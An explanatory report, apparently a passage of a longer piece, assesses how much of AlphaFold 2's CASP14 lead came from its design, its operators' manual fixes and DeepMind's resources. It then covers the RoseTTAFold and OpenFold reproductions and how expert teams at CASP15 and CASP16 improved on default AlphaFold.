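After CASP14, the organisers declared that the problem of computing structures from sequences was solved, "at least for single, ordered, proteins", as Kryshtafovych and colleagues put it. Blopig, a blog by protein researchers in Oxford, describes AlphaFold 2 as a general and accurate method for predicting a protein's structure from its sequence, but adds that it actually starts from an alignment of many sequences.

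That qualification is one of the main objections to the word "solved". A protein folds without any information about its relatives, so a full solution might have to predict its structure without that information. Kryshtafovych and colleagues reply that accuracy on the free-modelling targets of CASP14 no longer fell as alignments became smaller. But there were only 23 such domains, and accuracy did decline below about 30 sequences in DeepMind's much larger sample. AlphaFold 2 had still greatly reduced the need for related sequences, and some predictions in that sample were highly accurate with only a single sequence.

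Another objection is that AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's final structure but not how the protein folds into it. Its intermediate structures are steps in a calculation, and some are physically impossible. Kryshtafovych and colleagues dispute the old argument that a protein must follow a special pathway because it has too many possible shapes to search at random. A protein's energy falls gradually as it folds, which guides it towards its final shape, and researchers have designed many proteins that fold even though no one planned a pathway. This explains why a program can predict the structure without simulating the process, but not how a particular protein folds or why it sometimes misfolds.

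AlQuraishi accepted the word "solution" in a limited sense, though he acknowledged that reasonable people could disagree about it. He thought AlphaFold 2 could predict the structure of an ordinary single chain to within 3 or 4 Å more than 90 per cent of the time, given a list of related sequences. He regarded most of the remaining problems, including complexes and unusual amino acids, as engineering that might be very laborious but had a known route to success. The exception was the folding process, which he considered an unsolved scientific problem.

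A good score did not guarantee that a model was accurate enough for every purpose. Crystallographers could use most of the CASP14 models they tested to interpret X-ray data, and AlphaFold 2's models helped laboratories solve three difficult crystal structures during the round. AlphaFold 2 also placed the side chains of a zinc-binding site correctly in T1056, although it did not model the zinc. Its model of T1053, a two-domain bacterial kinase, matched 90 per cent of the structure to within 1.3 Å RMSD, but a program that searches for binding sites did not correctly identify where the small molecule ADP binds.

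Most proteins work together with other molecules, but CASP14 showed much less progress in predicting protein complexes. Its separate contest for complexes had 22 targets, and the assessors found only a small overall improvement since 2018.

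## Whether the model, its operators or DeepMind's resources won

DeepMind entered AlphaFold 2 at CASP14 as a human group, so its staff usually had three weeks per target and could change any prediction by hand. Some of its lead over the expert teams may therefore have come from its operators' skill. Some may also have come from computers and full-time engineers that university laboratories lacked. The operators' contribution can be estimated quite closely from DeepMind's own account, but the contribution of its resources is harder to estimate because they also helped to produce the model.

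### What the operators did

One researcher at a time ran AlphaFold 2 during the contest, on a weekly rota, according to Jumper and colleagues. The program produced its models within a day, and usually much faster. The researcher then went through a standard set of checks:

- whether pLDDT, the program's estimate of its own accuracy, was low over much of the chain;
- whether the network had predicted distances that the finished structure did not contain, which can mean that the protein has a second shape;
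- whether the five models were suspiciously alike, given a low pLDDT or what biologists knew about the protein;
- whether any atoms overlapped or neighbouring residues lay too far apart.

The AlphaFold team submitted predictions for almost all targets without any manual changes. When a prediction looked doubtful, the team looked for a workaround before the deadline, then tried to improve the program so that it would not need one again. In its account, the team does not mention using the server models that CASP releases to human groups, which had helped Zhang's human group and MULTICOM in 2018.

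Three targets took substantial work. One was T1024, a transport protein with an inward-opening and an outward-opening form. The target information didn't indicate which form the laboratory had captured. AlphaFold 2's five models were nearly identical, so they covered only one form. The database search had found 88 good templates, some of each form. The team gave the network only the templates of the missing form, but the prediction hardly changed. They suspected that the alignment, with 5,702 sequences, outweighed the templates. They removed the alignment, and the prediction followed the templates. They then put back the top 30 sequences and got a good model of the missing form.

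DeepMind submitted two of the original models first, then three from the new procedure. The whole-chain TM-score of the best of the five rose from 0.68 to 0.93. The first model stayed the same, so this work did not improve AlphaFold 2's ranking.

T1044 is a 2,180-residue RNA polymerase, an enzyme that copies genetic information into RNA. CASP also released nine parts of it as separate targets. For four of these parts, searching a database with the part's own sequence found few related sequences, while searching with the full sequence found many more for the same region. Predicting the full chain in one run improved some parts but left others loose or almost unfolded. DeepMind had trained the network on pieces of 256 residues, and the team concluded that it probably could not handle a chain so much longer.

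To work around this, they first cut the columns for each part out of the full alignment and predicted the parts separately. They then gave four of the resulting models to the network as artificial templates for a new prediction of the full chain, and cut the models they submitted from that prediction. The table shows GDT_TS for the three parts that changed most and the average for all nine.

| Prediction | T1033 | T1040 | T1043 | Average of nine parts |
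|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each part alone, with its own alignment | 44.0 | 55.0 | 16.6 | 67.4 |
| Full chain, original program | 85.7 | 30.8 | 53.2 | 76.7 |
| Each part alone, with columns from the full alignment | 89.0 | 70.0 | 76.2 | 81.6 |
| Full chain with artificial templates (submitted) | 87.7 | 71.7 | 83.3 | 85.4 |
| Full chain, automatic program at the end of CASP14 | 87.0 | 69.2 | 82.3 | 86.5 |

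The work on T1064, the coronavirus protein, came closest to what expert teams traditionally did. The first search found only 19 related sequences, and the predicted structure had a low pLDDT. The team tried other databases and kept the 24-sequence alignment that gave the highest pLDDT. They also built an experimental version of the network with four linked copies. Its training loss depended almost entirely on whichever copy did best, so the copies could predict different shapes instead of all predicting a similar compromise.

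This version might have overestimated the accuracy of its models, so the team tested it on five other viral proteins and found that models with a higher pLDDT were still generally more accurate. They also knew from the literature that the target protein has nine strands, and models with a higher pLDDT had more of their residues in strands. They ran the experimental version five more times and submitted the two models with the highest pLDDT as their first and second choices.

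### How much the operators added

AlphaFold 2's submitted first models had an average GDT_TS of 88.01. Without the interventions, the program as it stood when CASP released each target would have averaged about 86.9, which is 1.14 points lower. Smaller interventions on seven other targets did not change any first model's score.

The figure of 1.14 points per domain may be too low. It amounts to about 105 points over 92 domains. For the nine parts of T1044, the submitted models scored 162 points more than the team's separate predictions of each part, and 78 points more than the original full-chain prediction. Only the 78 points fit within the total of 105, so Jumper and colleagues seem to have assumed that the unadjusted program would have predicted T1044 as a single chain. If it had instead predicted the nine parts separately, as CASP listed them, the interventions would have added about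 2 points per domain, and the program alone would have averaged about 86.0.

Jumper and colleagues do not give the runner-up's average GDT_TS for the same 92 domains. The closest comparison covers the 38 most difficult domains, where AlphaFold 2 led a composite of the best first models from all other groups by about 18 points. If the operators' entire gain fell on those 38 domains, removing that gain would reduce the lead to about 15 points, or to about 13 on the less favourable count. The lead over BAKER, the actual runner-up, would be at least as large.

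By the same calculation, the work on T1064 seems to have added about 26 points. Without this intervention, the most laborious one, AlphaFold 2 would have scored about 61 on that protein. It would probably still have come first, since the next best group scored 42.9.

DeepMind also changed the program during the contest. After the trouble with T1044, it trained the network further on pieces of 384 residues and used the improved version for T1080, T1091, T1095 and later targets. When the team ran every target through the improved program, its first models came within 0.01 points of the submitted ones, an average of 88.00. On T1024 and T1044, the automatic program did slightly better over the whole chain than the team had by hand.

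DeepMind's researchers still contributed, because they noticed the failure on long chains, worked out a likely cause and chose the remedy. Retraining on longer pieces did not give the network the answer to T1044, but the team had designed the improvement around that target, so the improved program's score on it is not a blind result. The best estimate for the AI alone in the contest is therefore 86 to 87. The program scored 88.00 without help afterwards, when its developers had turned their manual fixes into software.

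### Computers and staff

Jumper and colleagues trained AlphaFold 2 on 128 cores of Google's TPU v3, a chip designed for neural networks. The main training took about a week and a later stage on longer pieces of protein took four more days, for a total of about 34,000 core-hours. The finished system took more computing than that, because DeepMind first had to train a network to produce the predicted structures used as training data, and it trained five models for the contest.

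In *Nobel Laureate John Jumper*, a talk to start-up founders, Jumper compared each core to roughly one GPU, the graphics chip most laboratories use to train neural networks. He thought academic researchers could afford the final training run. In his view, most of the computing went into "the ideas that didn't work", which the figures for the final run do not include.

In his Nobel lecture, *Building chemical and biological intuition into protein structure prediction*, Jumper (2024) recounted that the team spent time after AlphaFold 1 on predicting structures without evolutionary information, to learn how to build physics into the network. The system that won CASP14 still used evolutionary information. A laboratory with fewer people and computers can do less exploration of this kind, even if some of it turns out to be useful.

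University researchers ran into limits on computing. In *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, AlQuraishi writes that his group had worked for two years on networks that operate directly on atoms in space, as part of AlphaFold 2 does. The computing requirements slowed them down, and DeepMind succeeded first. The Baker laboratory ran into similar limits in 2021, when it built a network with ideas from AlphaFold 2. Baek and colleagues could not fit large proteins into their computers' memory during training, so they trained on two separate stretches of the chain totalling 260 residues.

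DeepMind also used a lot of computing to make its predictions, with 5 to 40 GPUs running for hours to days per protein, according to its chief executive, Demis Hassabis. AlQuraishi found this baffling for a network of this kind. Most of the computing was unnecessary, because the repeated runs for each protein hardly improved accuracy. Without them, a single model of a 384-residue protein takes about a minute on one GPU. Heavy computing at prediction time therefore explains little of the lead.

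Staff numbers are harder to compare. DeepMind's paper on its CASP14 entry has 33 authors, 19 of whom contributed equally, while Liu and colleagues' paper on MULTICOM's entry has five. Author lists are a rough guide, since DeepMind's includes managers and one academic collaborator, and Jumper described the group that did the work as small. But DeepMind could support its researchers with professional software practices. Automatic tests checked individual components, and a daily test of the whole system showed whether any change had made the predictions worse.

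### AlQuraishi's explanation and its difficulties

AlQuraishi thought the AlphaFold team's members were the most important reason for its success, and that different people at DeepMind would probably have produced a different result. He ranked the organisation of the work second, though he accepted that money and computers had also helped.

University laboratories exist partly to train scientists, so students and postdoctoral researchers leave about when they become good at the job. DeepMind's researchers were professionals who stayed for years and had little administrative work. Academics also have to build individual reputations, which discourages them from spending several years on a small part of someone else's project. DeepMind's CASP14 abstract listed 18 joint first authors. AlQuraishi took this as a sign that its staff could work towards one goal without competing for credit, and called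 the result "fast and focused" research.

He thought this approach suited problems with a clear objective, but he did not recommend it for all of science. Structure prediction had such an objective, along with plenty of data and a public ranking every two years. In most of biology, finding the right question is the harder part. The speed of progress also had a drawback. If the same progress had taken ten years instead of four, he expected that several laboratories would have published different ideas, some of them useful for other problems. Instead, other scientists would see only the approach that DeepMind chose to publish.

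Tencent's results cast some doubt on the idea that resources alone explain DeepMind's win. Tencent is also a large technology firm with an AI laboratory, and its tFold groups also used attention, but they finished behind the Baker laboratory, a university group, at CASP14. This is weak evidence about money, because Tencent may have assigned far fewer people to the task.

In reply, Jumper puts more weight on ideas. He divides what a machine learning project needs into data, computing and research, and thinks people talk too much about the first two. He estimates that AlphaFold 2 scored about 30 GDT points more than AlphaFold 1, and no single component accounts for most of that gain. After CASP14, many researchers credited equivariance, meaning that the network treats a protein the same way whichever direction it faces. When DeepMind removed the part of the network that provides it, accuracy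 fell by only two or three points. Jumper attributes the rest of the gain to many medium-sized ideas.

This reply is partly compatible with AlQuraishi's view. If success depended on many moderate improvements that had to work together, a stable team with enough computing power to test hundreds of variations had an advantage, even if the final network took little computing power to train. The reply does count against the simpler explanation that DeepMind won by training the same kind of model on bigger computers.

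### Data and ideas that every team could use

AlphaFold 2's most expensive input was its training data, which came from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that experimental laboratories had filled over about 50 years. Any CASP team could download the same structures for free. Jumper puts the cost of determining one structure at around $100,000. At that price, the roughly 132,000 different structures in a later reconstruction of AlphaFold 2's training set represent about $13 billion of laboratory work.

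Most of the sequence data was also available to other teams. DeepMind searched public databases with standard academic programs. One database, BFD, was custom-made and held 2.2 billion protein sequences in 66 million families, but its makers released it publicly and several other CASP teams used it.

Some of the important ideas had also come from universities. AlQuraishi and a group led by John Ingraham had each published a network that could learn to predict structure from sequence end to end. Neither network was competitive in accuracy, and AlQuraishi thinks using little or no evolutionary information may have been a mistake. Other academic groups had developed networks that handle rotation correctly.

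AlphaFold 2 needed shared data and ideas to reach its accuracy, but these cannot explain why DeepMind beat the other teams, which had them too. Only DeepMind had a design that combined them well. If that design was the main cause of its lead, other groups should have been able to match AlphaFold 2's accuracy once they knew the design. Two projects tested this, one working from a rough outline of the design and the other from a full description.

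### RoseTTAFold: rebuilding from an outline

In 2018, DeepMind gave two talks detailed enough for many groups to reproduce AlphaFold 1, and its staff answered questions freely. It disclosed little about AlphaFold 2 at first. AlQuraishi complained that its CASP14 presentation contained almost no detail and fell short of academic standards, but the Baker laboratory learned the design's five main advances from it.

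Minkyung Baek, a postdoctoral researcher in the laboratory, led the attempt to build something similar. Endpoints News' *'They have shown that this is not some impossible thing'* quotes her reaction to DeepMind's announcement: "It felt like I just lost my job." DeepMind had not yet published its method, so her team tried many ways of passing information between the parts of a network. Their first network, which exchanged information between the alignment and the table of residue pairs, was considerably better than trRosetta, the system behind the laboratory's CASP14 entries.

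The final version, RoseTTAFold, adds a third track for the three-dimensional coordinates and exchanges information among all three throughout the calculation. AlphaFold 2 builds its coordinates only after the Evoformer has finished processing the other two tracks. By 15 May 2021, less than six months after CASP14, RoseTTAFold was taking part in CAMEO, a continuous blind test for automatic servers. Over the next five weeks it outperformed every other server in the test on 69 medium and hard targets, though AlphaFold 2 did not take part.

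On the CASP14 targets, RoseTTAFold automatically produced clearly better predictions than BAKER, the human group that had come second, but it did not match AlphaFold 2. The models that RoseTTAFold rated as good (predicted lDDT above 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1) had an average error of 2.6 Å on these targets. AlQuraishi's median for AlphaFold 2 was 1.6 Å over all its predictions, good and bad. An average and a median are not strictly comparable, but the gap was evidently substantial. UW Medicine's press release, *Accurate protein structure prediction now accessible to all* (2021), says the team had "largely recreated" DeepMind's performance, which is a more generous assessment than the RoseTTAFold paper gives.

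RoseTTAFold improved on the laboratory's earlier system, trRosetta, by enough to matter in practice. Baek and colleagues took four sets of X-ray data that researchers had been unable to interpret using any known structure as a guide. RoseTTAFold's models made it possible to solve all four, while trRosetta's models failed on all of them.

RoseTTAFold also took little computing to run. Baker's Institute for Protein Design announced in *RoseTTAFold* (2021) that a prediction could take as little as ten minutes on a single gaming computer. That excludes about an hour and a half for the database searches. Baek and colleagues offered three possible reasons for the remaining gap: their computers limited the size of the network, DeepMind may have had a better design or training objective, and DeepMind used far more computing for each prediction. DeepMind later found that it could drop the repeated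 runs, which makes the last reason less likely.

One postdoctoral researcher and her colleagues had overtaken the best expert entry of 2020 in half a year, which weakens the claim that universities could not do such work. But they were following DeepMind's lead. GeekWire quotes Baker as saying, "Our work is really based on their advances." The team knew which ideas had worked and that high accuracy was possible. AlQuraishi considered knowing it was possible important in itself, because before CASP14 nobody could say whether the problem would take one year or a hundred. RoseTTAFold therefore cannot show how soon the laboratory would have reached the same point on its own.

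### OpenFold: rebuilding from the full description

DeepMind published a complete description of AlphaFold 2 in July 2021, along with code for running it, but did not release the training code or the alignments used in training. In *OpenFold* (2024), Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues, including senior author AlQuraishi, rebuilt both and trained the same design from scratch.

The training run used 44 Nvidia A100 GPUs and about 50,000 GPU-hours, or around 47 days if all the GPUs ran continuously. At an illustrative price of 2 dollars per GPU-hour, that would cost 100,000 dollars, which is Jumper's estimate of the cost of a single experimental structure. The network reached about 90 per cent of its final accuracy after only 1,500 GPU-hours.

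OpenFold was about as accurate as AlphaFold 2 on 90 domains from CASP15, the next round. *OpenProteinSet*, a paper on the training data, reports an average GDT_TS of 73.8 for OpenFold and 74.6 for AlphaFold 2. The difference is far smaller than the statistical uncertainty, and OpenFold did at least as well on exactly half of the domains. This is strong evidence that the published design, trained on public data, is enough to produce AlphaFold 2's accuracy without Google's chips or unpublished tricks.

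The reproduction was not fully independent, however. Like DeepMind, the OpenFold team added predicted structures to the experimental ones for training, but it used AlphaFold 2 itself to make its 270,000 predictions. *OpenProteinSet* attributes this choice to the "prohibitive costs" of training an initial network to make them. The team also trained OpenFold on experimental structures released up to December 2021, more than three years after DeepMind's cutoff.

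Other experiments by Ahdritz and colleagues suggest that training on AlphaFold 2's predictions was helpful but not decisive. They trained a version of OpenFold on only 10,000 experimental protein chains, with no predicted structures. It reached an lDDT of 0.81 on recent CAMEO proteins, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained model. That gap matters to a biologist who needs accurate details, but this version used less than 8 per cent of the experimental chains and a fraction of the training time.

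Trained on only 1,000 chains, OpenFold still reached an lDDT of 0.64. AlphaFold 1, trained on far more data, had a median of 0.62 at CASP13. Jumper cites this comparison as proof that research was worth a hundredfold increase in data. It is convincing evidence that research helped, but the hundredfold figure is rough because the two scores come from different sets of proteins, and CASP deliberately seeks out difficult ones. The small version of OpenFold also received full alignments for the proteins it predicted, and as Ahdritz and colleagues point out, alignments already contain a good deal of structural information.

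The project also shows why the price of a final training run understates the cost of developing a new design. Ahdritz and colleagues tested DeepMind's original training procedure in five runs. Two improved quickly, two improved only after a long delay and one never did. They then made a small change to how the loss capped large errors, and all 15 runs with that change succeeded. They had good reason to persist with a run that seemed stuck, because they had a detailed description of the method and knew that it worked. DeepMind's researchers had no such assurance when they developed the design. Even though the team had that description, the OpenFold paper has 34 authors, one more than DeepMind's account of its CASP14 entry, and the network was still in training for much of CASP15 in 2022.

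### How much of the lead each explanation can carry

The operators' manual work accounts for 1 to 2 points of GDT_TS per domain, and at most about 5 of the 18 points by which AlphaFold 2 led the composite of its rivals on the hardest proteins. Without that work, AlphaFold 2 would still have won by a wide margin. The public data explains none of the difference between the teams, because every team could use it.

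The model's design can explain most of the rest. Working from an outline of it, a university laboratory built a model that outperformed the laboratory's own second-placed entry but not AlphaFold 2. Another group matched AlphaFold 2 after the full description was available. The computing for a final training run was a real expense for a university, but not one that only a company could afford.

DeepMind's resources mattered mainly because they helped its researchers find that design first. No experiment can separate the researchers' contribution from that of the resources, since nobody knows what the same people would have achieved in a university, or what Baker's or AlQuraishi's group would have achieved with DeepMind's staff and computers. The best available indication is how long the field expected to need without such a leap. In 2018, AlQuraishi expected a typical error of about 4 Å by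 2022, and the second-best group of 2020 was close to that course. He forecast that most predictions would reach AlphaFold 2's level only in the late 2020s, which implies that DeepMind's people, organisation and computing together saved the field five to ten years. This is one expert's guess, and the speed with which the Baker laboratory followed suggests that the true figure could be lower.

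## What happened once the expert teams had AlphaFold

DeepMind released AlphaFold 2's code before CASP15 (2022), so any team could run it there. DeepMind did not enter CASP15 or CASP16 (2024). Other researchers entered AlphaFold with its standard settings, and their scores are a baseline for measuring what expert teams added to the program.

The best teams beat default AlphaFold in most categories. On single proteins they led by only a few points of GDT_TS, mainly by avoiding some of its worst failures. Their lead was larger on protein complexes and largest on antibodies bound to their targets. For drug-like molecules bound to proteins, default AlphaFold 3 was more accurate than any team. Most of the gains came from automatic pipelines that people had designed. Human judgement about a particular protein clearly helped in only a few cases.

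### CASP15: fewer failures with the same program

No team dominated CASP15 as AlphaFold 2 had dominated CASP14. *Tertiary structure assessment at CASP15* ranks 118 groups on 109 evaluation units, with PEZYFoldings first, UM-TBM second and Yang-Server third. All three used AlphaFold 2 in some way. The highest-ranked group that did not use it was the Baker laboratory, which ran RoseTTAFold2 and finished 28th.

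The table compares leading entries with two baselines. NBIS-af2-standard ran AlphaFold 2 much as DeepMind had released it. ColabFold is a public server that runs AlphaFold 2 on alignments from its own search. Yang comes from the same laboratory as Yang-Server. All figures are for first models. A GDT_TS below 45 counts as a wrong fold.

| Entry | Wrong folds | GDT_TS of 90 or more | Median GDT_TS |
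|---|---|---|---|
| PEZYFoldings | 6 of 107 | 50% | 89.7 |
| Yang | 3 of 108 | 47% | 89.3 |
| UM-TBM | 4 of 109 | 42% | 87.4 |
| ColabFold | 16 of 109 | 39% | 86.7 |
| Default AlphaFold 2 | 16 of 109 | 35% | 85.9 |

On a typical protein, the expert teams' advantage was small. UM-TBM's median score was less than a point above ColabFold's, but UM-TBM got only a quarter as many folds wrong. The choice between them would hardly have mattered to a biologist studying an ordinary bacterial enzyme, but for an unusual viral protein, UM-TBM might have produced a usable model when ColabFold did not.

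Most of the failures came from alignments with too few related sequences, a weakness that DeepMind's own tests had already shown. The assessors identified 18 units on which most groups did badly. Seventeen were free-modelling targets, and seven came from viruses.

The leading teams therefore put much of their effort into the alignments. They searched more databases, built several versions of each alignment and compared the resulting models. *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports that PEZYFoldings also searched archives of raw sequencing data. The team cleaned up its alignments with a protein language model, a network that learns patterns from protein sequences alone.

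Two small aphid proteins, T1130 and T1131, had no known relatives in the main public databases. A handful of groups still produced good models of T1130. They had apparently found related sequences in the supplementary files of a published paper, or in databases that other groups hadn't searched. A person can look through a paper's supplement better than a standard search program can, but AlphaFold 2 or a similar network still had to turn the sequences into a structure.

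Other teams combined AlphaFold 2 with their older software. UM-TBM used AlphaFold 2's predictions to guide the Monte Carlo search in I-TASSER, from Zhang's laboratory. Yang-Server ran both AlphaFold 2 and trRosettaX2, a relative of the Baker laboratory's trRosetta, and chose from the results.

UM-TBM and Yang-Server, both automatic servers, took two of the top three places, which servers had never done before in any CASP category. The developers had already built their expertise into the software.

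### Why running AlphaFold thousands of times helps

AlphaFold's calculation includes random choices, such as which sequences to take from a large alignment. A number called the seed determines these choices, so a different seed can produce a different model. For most proteins the models are nearly identical, but for difficult ones they can have different folds.

At CASP15, the Wallner group improved predictions of protein complexes with AFsample, which ran AlphaFold with many seeds, more recycling and varied alignments. AFsample also switched off random parts of the network during each prediction, which made the predicted structures more diverse.

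If AlphaFold finds the right arrangement of a complex in one run out of 100, five runs have about a 5 per cent chance of producing at least one good model, and 1,000 runs are almost certain to produce one. But about 990 of those 1,000 models will be bad, so the team needs a way to recognise the good ones. AlphaFold's confidence scores help, but they are sometimes highest for a wrong structure.

PEZYFoldings generated 1,000 to 2,000 models per target and submitted five. The model it ranked first was the best of the five slightly less than 20 per cent of the time, no better than chance. The five may have been so alike that the order hardly mattered. Its lead must have come from the overall quality of its models rather than from how it ranked the five it submitted.

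### CASP16: small leads on single proteins

DeepMind released AlphaFold 3 as a web server just as CASP16 began. Teams could choose which sequence to submit and run it with many seeds, but they could not supply their own alignments or run more than 20 jobs a day per account. Arne Elofsson of Stockholm University entered the server's standard output under the name AF3-server.

For single proteins, 125 human groups and 36 servers submitted models. The official assessment, *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), covers 74 evaluation units in the main phase and reports that for each one, at least one group predicted the correct fold. MULTICOM, one of the leading groups, still had the wrong fold in its first models for two of 84 domains, although its five submissions included a correct fold in both cases.

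Three groups from one laboratory, Yang, Yang-Server and Yang-Multimer, took the top places. On the 59 units that ColabFold could model, the highest-scoring group averaged 77.4 on GDT_HA, the stricter version of GDT_TS, and ColabFold averaged 72.2. This lead of 5.2 points was down from 6.9 at CASP15, where the corresponding scores were 71.6 and 64.7.

Both scores rose mainly because the CASP16 targets were easier. To correct for this, Yuan and colleagues paired the CASP16 units with CASP15 units on which ColabFold had done about equally well. On these pairs, the best models from any group averaged 81.0 in CASP16 and 80.8 in CASP15, so they had barely improved after two years of work and a new version of AlphaFold.

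The organisers think there was little room left for improvement. In *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2025), they argue that most models of single proteins are already as close to the experimental structure as the experiment's accuracy allows. Better methods can then raise the average only by improving the remaining bad predictions.

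The lead over AlphaFold 3 was smaller than the lead over ColabFold. In *AlphaFold3 at CASP16* (2025), Elofsson reports an average GDT_TS of 87.1 for the AlphaFold 3 server's first models and about 85.5 for AlphaFold 2. A few targets account for the difference.

MULTICOM's developers compared their own entry with AF3-server in *Boosting AlphaFold protein tertiary structure prediction through MSA engineering* (Liu, Neupane and Cheng, 2025). MULTICOM's first models had an average TM-score of 0.902 and AF3-server's 0.891, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.08). For the best of each entry's five models, the averages were 0.922 and 0.904, a statistically significant difference. MULTICOM had generated far more models than AF3-server, which usually ran a single job that produced five. MULTICOM therefore had better candidates, but it did not always identify the best one.

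### Second place or 29th

AF3-server's rank depends heavily on the scoring formula. Yuan and colleagues' ranking of first models put it second, with a score not significantly lower than the top group's, while Liu and colleagues put it 29th out of 120.

Liu and colleagues used GDT_TS alone and counted negative z-scores as zero, while the assessors combined nine measures and allowed z-scores as low as −2. One sixth of the assessors' score depended on how well a group estimated the accuracy of its own models. AF3-server did this better than any other entry, which probably helped AlphaFold 3 rise in the assessors' 2024 ranking. In one CASP13 assessment, AlphaFold 1 had missed first place because of its error estimates.

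AlphaFold 3's 29th place makes it look worse than it was. MULTICOM came fourth in the same ranking with a summed z-score of 33.4, while AF3-server had 25.7. Over 75 domains, the gap averages about 0.10 standard deviations per domain, compared with AlphaFold 2's lead of 1.67 over the runner-up in 2020. The teams between fourth and 29th place were close together because most of them were running AlphaFold.

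### What human judgement added

Elofsson's two CASP16 entries are a better test of human judgement than the earlier comparisons between human groups and servers. Both used the AlphaFold 3 server. He submitted the five models from one job as AF3-server. For the entry under his own name, he ran more seeds and chose among the models by their confidence scores and by eye.

The researcher's extra work made no significant difference. On single proteins, AF3-server's first models were slightly better on average because of two domains, but the difference disappeared when he compared the best of five models. He found no significant difference on complexes or RNA either. These results come from one researcher who intervened little on most targets, so a specialist who spent weeks on a single protein might have done better. The two entries also weren't completely separate, because he had to decide by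 hand where to cut targets that were too large for the server.

Human knowledge helped most clearly with T1257, a long fibre from the tail of a virus that infects bacteria. AlphaFold tends to fold such a protein back on itself so that its ends touch. In an early phase of CASP16, MULTICOM submitted a bent model. MULTICOM's developers knew that viral tail fibres are normally straight, so in the main phase they divided the protein into three overlapping segments. AlphaFold 3 predicted each segment as straight, and the developers joined them by aligning the overlaps. The new model had a GDT_TS of 78. Yuan and colleagues call this the most extreme case of human improvement in the round.

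The same strategy of combining AlphaFold with older knowledge failed on T1218, a bacterial toxin that pairs with a copy of itself. MULTICOM combined an AlphaFold 3 model with one it had built from the known structure of a related pair. This made the position of the two copies relative to each other more accurate, but the shape of each copy less accurate. On one of the protein's three domains, MULTICOM scored 2.4 standard deviations below the average.

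Much of the Yang laboratory's success came from a different idea. Its groups gave AlphaFold only the part of a protein's sequence that seemed likely to have a definite structure, just as experimenters often remove a protein's floppy ends before trying to crystallise it.

Their best example was H1258, a complex between the human protein LRRK2 and a smaller protein that regulates it. The Yang groups kept only residues 861 to 1014 of LRRK2, where the two proteins meet. Their models scored above 0.75 on DockQ, which rates from 0 to 1 how accurately a model reproduces the contact between two proteins. The models they made with all of LRRK2 scored about 0.4, similar to other groups' models. The trimmed models scored badly on overall shape because most of LRRK2 was missing, so they would be useful for studying the contact but not the whole complex.

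People came up with trimming but did not necessarily apply it by hand. Yang-Server, an automatic entry, produced one of the two best models of H1258. Kryshtafovych and colleagues also report that Yang-Server had the highest GDT_TS on single proteins of any individual group, including the human groups.

Computing access also mattered. In the early phase, the best groups on single proteins did not use AlphaFold 3. Yuan and colleagues suspect that the Yang laboratory had not yet had time to collect enough AlphaFold 3 models under the daily limit. The laboratory had more time in later phases, which reused many of the same proteins, and then took the lead.

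### Protein complexes

To predict the structure of a protein complex, a team must predict the shape of each protein and how the proteins fit together. AlphaFold-Multimer, a version of AlphaFold 2 that DeepMind trained on complexes, greatly improved these predictions. Zhang and colleagues report that at CASP14, in 2020, at least one group produced a successful model for 31 per cent of complexes. At CASP15, in 2022, when most teams used AlphaFold-Multimer, this rose to 90 per cent (37 of 41).

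The table compares the leading CASP16 teams with AlphaFold. The assessors counted a DockQ of 0.23 as acceptable and treated about 0.5 as the threshold for a reasonably good model. They produced the AlphaFold 3 figure for antibodies themselves, using 1,000 seeds, far more than a default run uses.

| Type of target | Score | AlphaFold | Leading team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complexes without antibodies | Average DockQ | 0.47 (ColabFold) | 0.59 |
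| Antibodies with their targets | Average DockQ | 0.05 (ColabFold), 0.27 (AlphaFold 3) | 0.47 (kozakovvajda) |
| Single RNA molecules | Average TM-score | 0.46 (AlphaFold 3) | 0.51 (Vfold) |

In 2024, the top team led ColabFold by 0.12 on complexes without antibodies, the same margin as at CASP15, when the scores were 0.55 and 0.43. But more groups beat ColabFold in 2024, and AlphaFold 3 is probably one reason. In Elofsson's comparison, the AlphaFold 3 server averaged 0.53 for first models and ColabFold 0.46. He used a different set of targets from the assessors, so subtracting his figures from theirs would not reliably show how far the teams led AlphaFold 3.

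The MULTICOM groups and Daisuke Kihara's Kiharalab did best when the assessors counted each group's best model. When they counted only first models, there was no statistically significant difference among the top 20 groups in the main phase. These teams relied on AlphaFold-Multimer or AlphaFold 3, built better alignments and generated thousands of models. Zhang and colleagues worried that the contest was moving "toward a competition of scale", with computing power replacing new methods.

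A project called MassiveFold gives a rough estimate of how much generating more models can improve accuracy on its own. It used versions of AlphaFold 2 to make about 8,000 models for most targets, and CASP gave them to all teams in a later phase. Elofsson found that MassiveFold's own submissions were about as accurate on complexes as the AlphaFold 3 server's, so an older network making thousands of models had matched a newer one making five. Access to the MassiveFold models helped some weaker teams, but the leading teams gained little because they had already generated large sets of models themselves.

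With so many models available, choosing the best one became the main difficulty. The AlphaFold 3 server ranked its best model of a complex first in 25 per cent of cases, compared with the 20 per cent expected from choosing randomly among five. Most leading teams managed less than 40 per cent, but PEZYFoldings achieved 58 per cent by correcting AlphaFold 2's confidence estimates.

Its correction uses a second network, which PEZYFoldings made by retraining AlphaFold 2 to refine finished models. The refined models were no more accurate than the originals, but the second network was better at judging accuracy. PEZYFoldings combined the two estimates as

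final pLDDT = (1 − s) × original pLDDT + s × refined pLDDT,

where s measures the similarity of the original and refined structures, from 0 to 1. Suppose AlphaFold 2 rates a model at 90 and the second network rates its refined version at 60. If the structures are very similar, with s = 0.8, the final estimate is 66. If s is only 0.2, the second network has rated a substantially different structure, so its opinion counts for less and the final estimate is 84.

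Teams could sometimes do better by using evidence that AlphaFold does not use. AlphaFold-Multimer and AlphaFold 3 accept templates of single chains but not of whole complexes. For the toxin T1218, a known structure showed how two related proteins pair up. AlphaFold's models of the pair had a DockQ close to 0, while the best submission scored 0.56. The top three models came from groups that used docking, which searches for the best way to fit models of separate proteins together. Zhang and colleagues think these groups may have used the known pair to choose among their models.

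Biologists may also know how many copies of each protein a complex contains. CASP16 withheld this information in its early phase. The top teams predicted the numbers correctly for more than 70 per cent of targets, but many of these were simple pairs. For two such pairs, many groups copied the arrangement of a related four-chain complex and got it wrong. Once CASP supplied the numbers, more than half of the 22 leading groups raised their average DockQ by over 0.05. *Practical Outcomes From CASP16 for Users in Need of Biomolecular Structure Prediction* recommends measuring the number of copies in the laboratory where possible, for example by weighing the intact complex with mass spectrometry.

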